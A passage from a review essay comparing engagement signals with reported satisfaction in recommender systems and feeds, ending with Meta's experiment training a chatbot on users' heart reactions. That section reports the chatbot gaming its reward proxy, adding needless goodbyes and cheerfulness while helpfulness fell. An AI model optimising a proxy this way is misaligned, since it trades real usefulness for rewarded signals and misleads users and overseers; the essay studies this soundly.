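*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × (the expected value of the best choice in the next state).

The reward *r* was 1 at the end of a session if the user came back within a week, and 0 otherwise. The state *s* summarised the recommendations the user had seen so far, and the action *a* was the next film to recommend. The algorithm learned from a year of old logs.

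The recommender designed to increase return visits had the lowest average satisfaction of the six, 2.62, though this was not significantly below the rating-trained recommender's. But it didn't bring people back more often, so the result is a poor test of return visits as a goal. People may return to a film site because it is the weekend or because they have finished a series, and old logs don't separate those reasons from good recommendations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers would need better information about why people return and a more complex model.

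### Auditing Twitter's feed

MovieLens users were looking for films, and the site did not have the news, arguments or friends that drew people to Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest tweets from accounts the user follows.

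The researchers recruited Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid the tweets from view. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten latest tweets from the participant's followed accounts through Twitter's data service. They left out advertisements and private tweets. On average, the two sets had 2.35 tweets in common.

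Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order and without being told which feed it came from. The survey took about half an hour and included two planted tweets to check attention. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers collected 1,730 usable responses from 806 people, some of whom took part up to four times. Because the order was random, fatigue or a bad mood should affect answers about both feeds equally.

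The main question was whether, when using Twitter, people want to be shown tweets like the one they were rating. "Yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. The question measures stated preference, meaning what people say they want to see, rather than their satisfaction with a session or with Twitter.

| Difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds, in SDs | All tweets | Political tweets only |
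|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author's anger, as readers judged it | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Since both feeds had similar numbers of political tweets, people must have preferred the engagement algorithm's selection of non-political tweets.

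Both differences are small in everyday terms. Political tweets scored about 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the ranked one, so people wanted most of the political tweets either feed showed them. The drop is equal to about six or seven readers in a hundred moving from "yes" to "indifferent".

The emotional differences were larger. The share of tweets expressing hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side rose from about 8.5% to 11.6%. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after seeing the ranked tweets, by 0.17 SD. The ranked feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the three negative emotions to fall and happiness to rise, because the feed is designed to keep people coming back.

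A plausible explanation for the lower scores is that people don't want the extra anger. However, in the audit's chronological feed, people wanted to see political tweets about as much as tweets in general, even though the political tweets made them more than three times as angry. Someone may want to know about a scandal because it is infuriating. To test whether anger lowers the scores, researchers would need to compare political tweets that report similar news in different tones.

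The types of engagement that Twitter rewarded may also have mattered. In their later audit of X, Epstein and colleagues compared users' stated values with the values expressed in posts they acted on. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41 for likes and reposts, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies it was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet replies carried far more weight than likes in the 2023 ranking formula. These correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people, but they suggest that a feed could match users' values better while still learning entirely from engagement.

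### What the tweet ratings can support

The audit found that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed showed people tweets they wanted only slightly more overall, and political tweets they wanted slightly less. The researchers did not record how participants used Twitter, so the evidence on engagement comes from the company's own tests, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent. Some readers take the audit as proof that engagement ranking makes Twitter users less satisfied, which is a broader claim than its findings support.

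Combining scores for single tweets also doesn't measure satisfaction with the service as a whole. A fan might say "yes" to each of ten tweets about the same football match and still find the feed tedious. Another user might want few of the tweets individually but value Twitter because it reliably brings news of an earthquake within minutes. As with the videos in the two-selves model, someone can want every item and still wish they had stopped sooner. Participants saw only about twenty tweets, one at a time, so their answers can't reflect these effects.

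The chronological feed is also a biased baseline, because it favours accounts that post often, particularly news organisations. The median tweet in it had 39 likes and was an hour and a half old, compared with 744 likes and 15 hours in the ranked feed. The chronological feed contains only accounts that the user chose to follow, which makes it harder to beat than its simple rule suggests. This may partly explain why the ranked feed beat it by only 0.06 SD.

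The sample was younger than Twitter's regular American users, and 77% of participants identified with or leaned towards the Democrats. This partisan lean matters most for the political results, because Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed departed further from Democrats' stated values than from Republicans'. A more balanced sample might therefore have shown a smaller drop for political tweets.

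### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks tweets by what users say they want. For each person, they pooled the tweets from both feeds, sorted them by that person's answers, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, and readers had reported feeling happier after reading its tweets.

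As a side effect, the simulated feed dropped tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed did not significantly improve how readers felt about their political opponents.

How far this result generalizes depends on the pool of tweets. The simulation had only about twenty to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for people to approve. A platform has thousands of candidates and might find some, but it would have to predict most of people's answers, while the simulation used their actual ones.

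The random tie-breaking probably mattered as well. An average score of about 0.5 requires at least half the answers to be "yes", so the typical participant approved of nine or more tweets. For many people, chance must have decided which approved tweets made the top ten. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. It still matched users' stated preferences as well as before, or nearly so.

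A more recent study casts doubt on the side effect. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to arrange news posts into the feed they would want. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, particularly near the top. Yet they contained about as much material from across the political divide as the engagement-maximising feed did. The participants may have been unusually open to other views, as 30% of those interviewed were political independents. Arranging a whole feed also differs from approving tweets one by one, because people can see when everything they have chosen is from one side.

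Judgments of a whole feed come closer to measuring satisfaction with a service than judgments of individual tweets do. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When people described what they wanted in a structured form instead, the result was close to even, at 33% for the new feed and 28% for the baseline. The benefit of ranking by stated preference therefore depends on how well a system learns those preferences, and a "yes" or "no" beside each tweet may be too crude a way to learn them.

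People may also keep to their stated preferences once they start scrolling. *Compass* (2026) reports a field study of video feeds in which users listed things they wanted to "See More" of or "Avoid". With the Compass system, their feeds contained more of the requested videos than feeds in the comparison group, and those videos took up a larger share of viewing time. But total viewing time could have risen or fallen. The comparison feeds also moved towards users' requests during the study, so asking people directly may help most at the start.

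### Later randomised experiments

The Twitter audit compared two sets of tweets at one moment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

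Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm reported 0.14 SD more use than those who stayed, but no significant change in well-being. Switching in the other direction reduced reported use by 0.06 SD, which was not quite significant, and also left well-being about the same.

These results fit the Twitter audit, in which engagement ranking also had little overall effect on what people said they wanted. They are only loosely comparable, however, because well-being depends on work, health and family as well as social media, and would barely change even if people found one feed much better than the other. The main results include no rating of the feed itself. Use was also self-reported, and the clearest effect comes from the quarter of participants who had turned the algorithm off before the study.

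The experiment also exposed a problem with using chronological feeds as a baseline. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative accounts. By the end, the share of posts from such accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Whom a user follows is therefore partly a result of earlier ranking, not just independent choice. Milli and colleagues had raised this possibility but could not test it with a single snapshot.

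*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both engagement and users' opinions of their experience. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension randomly gave each of 9,386 people either the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, all intended to reduce political hostility or inform people better. The extension logged active time, and surveys asked whether, in the previous two weeks on each platform, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The researchers combined the answers into an index on which higher scores mean better experiences.

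On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased it on X by 0.32. Reported experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD. The effects varied considerably between the five rankings.

| Change to the feed | Time on X (minutes a day) | Time on all three platforms (minutes a day) | Reported experience (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | +0.15 | −0.26 | −0.025 |
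| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | +0.48 | −0.06 | −0.016 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | +0.36 | +0.06 | −0.064 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.51 | −0.30 | −0.010 |
| Add news from credible sources | +0.19 | −0.03 | −0.068 |

Time spent was a poor predictor of reported experience. Of the changes tested, showing posts with cross-party appeal cut total use the most but had almost no effect on reported experience. The two changes that significantly worsened experience, adding news and challenging stereotypes, left total time nearly unchanged. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that the replacement posts may have displaced ones people valued.

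The rise in time spent on X is hard to reconcile with the usual view that platforms have already tuned their feeds to keep people on them as long as possible. If they had, outsiders who rearranged the posts for other reasons should have reduced the time spent, as they did on Facebook. X may have been optimising for something other than time, such as replies, or not optimising very well. A study that compares a platform's feed with an alternative therefore can't assume that the platform's feed is more engaging.

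The ranking that lowered toxic posts is the most relevant to the Twitter audit because it tests whether hostile posts are what people dislike about engagement ranking. Demoting those posts did not measurably improve people's experience, and the uncertainty in the estimate allows for an improvement of at most about 0.02 SD on the index. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and many participants also used their phones, which would dilute any effect. The index is also fairly insensitive, since a person who saw thirty upsetting posts in two weeks and now sees ten would still answer "yes" when asked whether they had seen any.

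Both large experiments showed that changing the ranking can alter how much people use a service without much changing what they report. Neither tested a feed that ranked posts by users' own ratings or asked people how satisfied they were with their feed. Platforms can do both, because they control the ranking and can survey millions of people.

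## Platforms' own experiments with engagement ranking and satisfaction surveys

A platform can keep thousands of users on an old ranking for years and compare them with everyone else. But companies publish few of these comparisons, and they choose which ones. Much of what outsiders know comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who backed up their workshop discussions with company posts, court records and leaked Facebook documents. Companies may be more candid internally than in public, but many of the leaked results are a single number with no margin of error.

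### Chronological feeds and time spent

People used the service less in all the public tests of chronological feeds that Cunningham and colleagues list. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on Facebook, and their time was still falling when the test ended. The three-month tests of 2020, described earlier, found larger drops on both Facebook and Instagram. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Staff from several platforms described similar drops in time spent and retention that lasted months or years.

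These tests leave little doubt that the companies' rankings increase use, although predicted engagement may not cause all of the effect. The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters, and the tests changed only what viewers saw. If everyone moved to a chronological feed, people who post would probably adapt, for example by posting more often to stay near the top.

Some people may have used the chronological feed less because it was worse, not because they were less hooked. In the 2020 tests, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in the chronological feed than in the normal one on Facebook, and 20% higher on Instagram.

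### When a short test gives the wrong answer

Engagement can also rise because a service gets worse. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the search results were so poor. Linden (2012), commenting on the paper, recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon. The pop-ups stayed up for months before staff could show that they were hurting both customers' happiness and revenue.

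A simple identity helps to explain the Bing result:

queries per user = queries per visit × visits per user.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, report that Bing judges changes by a combination of revenue and measures of user experience, including visits per user. This makes a change less likely to pass merely because it forces people to make more queries. Suppose someone visits ten times a month and makes two queries per visit, for a total of 20. A bug that worsens the results and forces them to make 2.2 queries per visit raises the total to 22. If they later tire of the bad results and visit only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment would detect only the rise.

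Changes to feed ranking have also had opposite short-term and long-term effects on engagement. When YouTube began to demote sensational, tabloid-like videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite when it removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these terms penalised clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

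A manager who looked only at the early figures would have cancelled YouTube's change and extended Facebook's. The later figures probably differed because people take time to learn what a feed is like. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the disappointed reader slightly less likely to open the app next month.

Neither YouTube's result nor Facebook's includes a measure of satisfaction, although these cases are often cited as proof that engagement and satisfaction conflict. In both, early engagement conflicted with later engagement, so a company that cared only about use would have made the right decision if it had waited. The Facebook evidence is also limited. The one-month figure comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a journalist's book, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later drop. Reversals also make better stories than tests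 in which the early result held up, so we can't judge how common reversals are from a few famous examples.

Facebook had some direct evidence that engagement can conflict with what people say they like. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In an internal analysis from 2020, posts with very high reach were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Those ratings are judgments about society, though, and a person can be satisfied with a post they think does harm.

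### How a survey becomes a ranking signal

In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time, which reduced clicks at first but improved retention in the long run. It later began to use surveys, partly because of clickbait. In a 2019 post, YouTube said it had since shifted its focus from views to viewer satisfaction, which it measured with likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". Arab News reported that the company used a huge, continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. YouTube's engineers wanted to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing.

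Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using item-level surveys. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The platform shows a question after a random sample of views.
2. Analysts weight the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't. If sports fans are twice as likely to answer as other users, each fan's answer counts half as much.
3. Engineers train a model to predict the answer from information that is available for every view.
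4. The ranking formula adds the prediction, multiplied by a weight.

Suppose video A has an engagement score of 0.60 and a 50% predicted chance of satisfying the viewer, while video B has a score of 0.55 and a 70% chance. If the ranking system adds half of the predicted chance to the engagement score, A's total is 0.85 and B's is 0.90, so B now ranks above A.

Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes and comments, since a small minority of users produce most of these signals and can use them to manipulate the ranking. The weighting in step 2 is less reliable because it corrects only for differences the platform can observe. It would not help if annoyed sports fans were more likely to answer than contented ones.

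The predictions also depend partly on engagement. On Facebook Reels, for example, the survey model takes the main system's predictions of users' actions as inputs. It can learn that a long watch without a like often ends in a poor rating, and so weight engagement signals better. But if two videos have the same predicted actions and similar other features, the model will predict similar ratings for both, even if people would rate one much higher.

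On one platform, predicted and actual survey answers typically have a correlation of 0.2, so the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. If half the variation in answers were noise, the correlation with people's underlying opinions would be 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28, which is still weak. The same model may also work better for cat videos than for politics, so a platform may need extra survey data on the subjects where mistakes matter most.

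The choice of question also matters. Workshop participants found that people rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which leaves little to learn from. YouTube at one point offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", to separate decent videos from excellent ones. Companies may also choose a question for the answers it produces, and can then use those answers to justify a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

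### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta compared a survey question explicitly about retention with two more familiar questions on a large social media platform. They showed each question separately, right after a recommended video, and collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Measure | What users were asked | Answers |
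|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Retentive Relevance correlated at 0.63 with Worth Your Time and at 0.58 with Interest Matching. The researchers calculated these figures from each user's average answers about a type of content. Averaging removes some noise, so the correlations for single videos are probably lower. Answers about returning were closer to Worth Your Time for practical content such as learning and DIY, and closer to Interest Matching for subjects such as celebrities and fashion.

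Bakhshi and colleagues argue that survey answers also contain information that engagement signals lack. They measured the mutual information between the answers and each engagement signal, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and found values below 0.15 for every signal. These values are weaker evidence than they seem, because likes, shares and comments are rare enough that low values are to be expected. If people share 1% of the videos they see, the mutual information between sharing and anything else can't exceed about 0.08 bits, even if survey answers predicted every share.

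Better evidence comes from a model that predicted whether people would return the next day, using 28 days of each user's behaviour and that day's activity. Adding the Retentive Relevance answer raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Neither of the other two answers improved it significantly. The result is good for Meta, but it suggests that satisfaction and retention may not go together. Worth Your Time is the closest of the three questions to satisfaction, and a company that chose its survey by how well it predicts return would discard it.

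Retentive Relevance partly serves engagement because its designers built it to predict whether users would return. Users' answers are also forecasts rather than evaluations. Someone hooked on celebrity gossip may truthfully answer "very likely" and wish it were otherwise. Someone who has just learned to fix a dripping tap may be delighted with the video but have no reason to watch another like it.

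To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict a favourable answer and adjusted each video's score as follows, where *p* is the predicted probability:

- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus;
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*;
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

They then ran a 14-day A/B test. Visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that is about one extra visit every 22 months. Like rates rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. Complaints are a direct sign of unhappiness, so this suggests that the system's main benefit was removing some videos people disliked.

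The published results include no survey outcome, so they don't show whether people who saw the new ranking answered any of the three questions more favorably. Bakhshi and colleagues also acknowledge that a two-week test and next-day return can't establish long-run value to users.

### Kuaishou and Facebook Reels

Kuaishou has published two systems that learn from its satisfaction question. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that viewers often watch a video long enough for it to count as a click and then report being dissatisfied. In a week of data from 9,756 users, 29% of the questionnaire answers were negative. The researchers used these answers to train a satisfaction model, which they compare to the reward models used to train language models. They used it to fill in the missing answers for other views, and the recommender then learned to predict both clicks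 and satisfaction.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues used satisfaction largely to predict engagement. They tested the system on old data by checking how well it predicted each user's next click. In a seven-day live test on 10% of the main traffic, it raised watch time per user by 0.12% and the ratio of positive to negative feedback by 0.33%. The feedback consisted of actions such as likes and shares, and the researchers reported no questionnaire results from the live test.

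The 2026 system, from Li and colleagues, gives the answers more direct influence. Because there are so few of them, ordinary training would let clicks and watch times drown them out. The system therefore learns from the questionnaire in a separate, small set of parameters, and an additional term pushes the main ranking to put satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. The quantity it minimises is

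total loss = behaviour loss + *λ*₁ × questionnaire loss + *λ*₂ × alignment loss,

where the two *λ*s set how much the survey matters. The first term still trains the ranking to match what viewers do.

The seven-day test mentioned earlier covered two parts of the app. Watch time rose by 0.56% in one and 0.46% in the other. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, respectively, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. These are among the few published figures that show engagement and reported satisfaction rising in the same live experiment.

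One weakness is that Kuaishou doesn't survey viewers who skip a video within the first few seconds. If the new ranking led people to skip bad videos faster, those videos would drop out of the survey and satisfaction would appear to rise. The number of views grew slightly more than watch time did, which is a faint sign of this. The Meta researchers avoided the problem by also surveying people who had skipped the video.

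Meta reports much larger gains from the interest question on Facebook Reels. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and "total user engagement" rose by 5.2%. Meta doesn't define "total user engagement" or give the length of the test, so it is hard to tell why the engagement gain is about ten times Kuaishou's. Matching someone's interests is also only part of satisfying them, since a football fan can dislike a bad video about football.

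Meta also reports that this ranking improved retention, although Interest Matching answers did not help predict next-day return in the other study. Both findings can be true because a model trained on many answers can improve the selection of hundreds of videos in a person's feed, even though a single answer about one video may do little to predict whether that person returns the next day.

| Survey used in the ranking | Length of test | Change in use | Change in survey answers |
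|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to return (Meta) | 14 days | Visits +0.03% | Not reported |
| Satisfaction (Kuaishou, 2024) | 7 days | Watch time +0.12% | Not reported |
| Satisfaction (Kuaishou, 2026) | 7 days | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Match with interests (Facebook Reels) | Not stated | Engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4% |

Use rose in every test, which is good evidence that a platform can give some weight to survey answers without losing engagement, but poor evidence that satisfaction and engagement never conflict. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes the main goal of content platforms as increasing users' time spent and loyalty. A company with that goal would be unlikely to launch a system that raised satisfaction by 2% and cut watch time by 2%, and the system's designers would have less reason to publish a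 paper about it.

All four systems also added a survey signal to a ranking that still relied heavily on engagement. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description of the video feed, still says that the order depends on which videos a user is most likely to engage with. A more informative experiment would vary the weight on predicted satisfaction across several groups of users, from zero up to a level at which watch time clearly falls, and survey every group. If satisfaction kept rising after watch time began to fall, the platform would know how much satisfaction it was giving up for engagement.

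### Clicks without real interest

A platform can also try to clean up its engagement data without surveys. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what they call tolerance, in which a user clicks on something out of curiosity, realises it isn't interesting, and carries on for a while anyway. Most systems record this as a success.

They first ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. About 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted when they spent a long time on a recommendation and then found it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. People are not very reliable at predicting whether they will quit, and the wording made agreement more likely. The complaint is believable, but developers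 may be more critical of algorithms than most users.

The researchers then changed the training data on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Until then, every click had counted as a positive example. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the user watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. In two tests, the system treated all other clicks as negative examples. In another two, it treated them as weak positives and gave them less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's average. In each test, 80,000 users received the new ranking for seven days.

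| Treatment of shallow views | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results varied so much that none of the four retention gains is clearly different from zero on its own. Together they are more convincing, since retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days. Time on the platform fell in three of the four tests. Two common measures of engagement therefore appear to have moved in opposite directions, so a team's decision to adopt the change would have depended on which measure it was trying to maximise.

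Zou and colleagues suggest that the lost time was time users had been wasting. This is plausible, but they didn't ask users about satisfaction or regret during the tests. The new rule may instead have led the system to recommend shorter videos, since people tend to finish a larger share of short videos than of long ones. The rule also compares users with their own averages, so it will classify much of anyone's viewing as tolerance, even if they enjoyed everything they watched. A short survey after a sample of the views classified this way would show how many of them users regretted.

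### Why overall satisfaction rarely moves

Ranking can affect people's answers about individual videos but seldom affects their answers about the service as a whole. Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they used user-level satisfaction surveys to evaluate new features or longer-term progress. Participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect on these surveys.

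The best-known exception is Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between people. The switch was one of the largest changes the company had ever made to its feed. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a group that kept the old ranking. Changes in other measures, covering satisfaction with the feed and its relevance, were barely significant or not significant.

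The gap between engagement and satisfaction may be small, so a better ranking would gain little. Alternatively, the survey may be too imprecise to detect a gap that matters.

Sampling noise is part of the problem. Suppose 30% of users normally give the top score. A rise of 0.5% could mean an increase to 30.15%, or to 30.5% if the document meant percentage points. An experiment would need about 1.5 million answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change, and about 130,000 for the larger one. If 1% of people respond, a company would have to survey almost 300 million users across both groups to detect the smaller change.

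The effects are small partly because a new ranking changes only some of the posts people see. If it replaces one post in twenty, and people rate the replacements 0.5 SD higher than the posts they lost, average satisfaction with the feed's posts rises by only 0.025 SD. Ratings of the whole service will probably rise even less, because they also depend on friends, advertisements, privacy scandals and app crashes. Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. A 1% average change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them and nothing for the rest.

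Product changes do affect answers to narrower survey questions, and one platform said at the workshop that "a narrow scope works". When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. Facebook built a model that predicted which posts people would dislike from small signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner. Using it in the ranking raised answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

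But noise can't explain every null result. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their well-being after the 2018 change and found no difference between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The change therefore had very little effect on general well-being, at least over that period and for the average user.

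The 2018 result still provides little evidence about the gap between engagement and satisfaction, because both groups had feeds ranked largely by engagement. The company had changed which interactions counted most, so comparing the groups can't show how much happier people would be with a feed built around their own ratings.

Platforms could test how sensitive their surveys are by making a change that everyone agrees is bad. For example, they might show consenting users a feed with many more repeated posts. If overall satisfaction stayed the same, the lack of change in other experiments would be very weak evidence that those experiments did no harm. That evidence would be much stronger if satisfaction fell sharply in the test.

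Small effects matter because they can accumulate. Suppose a company launches 50 changes over several years, each of which raises engagement and lowers satisfaction by 0.01 SD. An ordinary A/B test would not detect the harm from any one of them, but if the effects added up, satisfaction would fall by half an SD. To detect the decline, the company would have to keep some users on the old version throughout and survey both groups. Workshop participants also recommended asking users about a single session, which is broad enough to cover more than one video but recent enough for the ranking to visibly affect their answers.

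## Assistants trained on users' reactions in production

Unlike a feed, which can only rank existing posts, an AI assistant writes its own replies, so training can move it towards whatever wording earns the most reward. Companies also collect some signals from assistants that are not clearly either engagement or reported satisfaction.

| Signal | What the user does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
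| Conversation length, daily return | Keeps using the assistant | Passive engagement |
| Request for a new reply | Rejects one reply in the hope of a better one | Engagement, but close to a verdict on the reply |
| Heart or thumb | Volunteers an opinion | In between |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two replies when the service shows both | Solicited preference between replies |
| Star rating on request | Answers a question about one reply | Solicited satisfaction with that reply |

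Heart reactions are voluntary, so a count of them can't distinguish a user who gets a correct answer about a tax form from one who gets a useless answer if both close the app without reacting.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training an assistant on users' reactions. Companies normally train assistants on the judgments of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators may not want what ordinary users want, and instead use hearts from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users give a heart by pressing and holding a reply, but do so for only about 0.1% of replies. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the chatbot, and often come at the end of a conversation.

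The researchers first trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model would have enough positive examples to learn from. All other replies counted as negative examples, including good ones that users hadn't marked. On later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send hearts after a refusal.

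The team then checked whether the predictions matched what users did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the check could not show what would happen when a version was trained that way.

The researchers trained three versions of a larger model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, a reward model selected the best, and training made similar replies more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by models that had learned from annotators. They differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least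 a million prompts for each.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The 28% rise is much more certain than the 9.7% rise, which has a reported margin of 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation of that margin treats every prompt as independent, even though Meta assigned users, not prompts, to versions. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true margin is wider.

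The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret than the 16% drop that Han and colleagues report, because the zero point of the score is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, using a formula in which the chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If the published averages are on that scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's reply to that of the version that gave hearts the most weight about 56% of the time. For the version with the lower weight, the figure would be about 52%. These losses are real but would be hard to notice in a single conversation.

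The goodbyes were easier to notice. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

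This is the "causal" failure from the theory of proxies. Satisfied people often end a chat warmly and leave a heart, so goodbyes and hearts go together in the training data, but adding a goodbye doesn't make anyone satisfied. The added goodbyes also explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. Replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, so raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the increase probably came from replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

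Whether users were worse off depends on whose judgment counts. The helpfulness score reflects annotators' preferences, and hearts were used because annotators may be wrong about what users want. A user who likes a warmer chatbot might accept slightly less helpful answers. The needless goodbyes are better evidence of over-optimisation, since a farewell in reply to "hello" is a bad answer by almost anyone's standard. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. That would rule out many of the goodbyes, but annotators' preferences would again determine which replies could be rewarded.

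### Why the link to retention doesn't validate hearts

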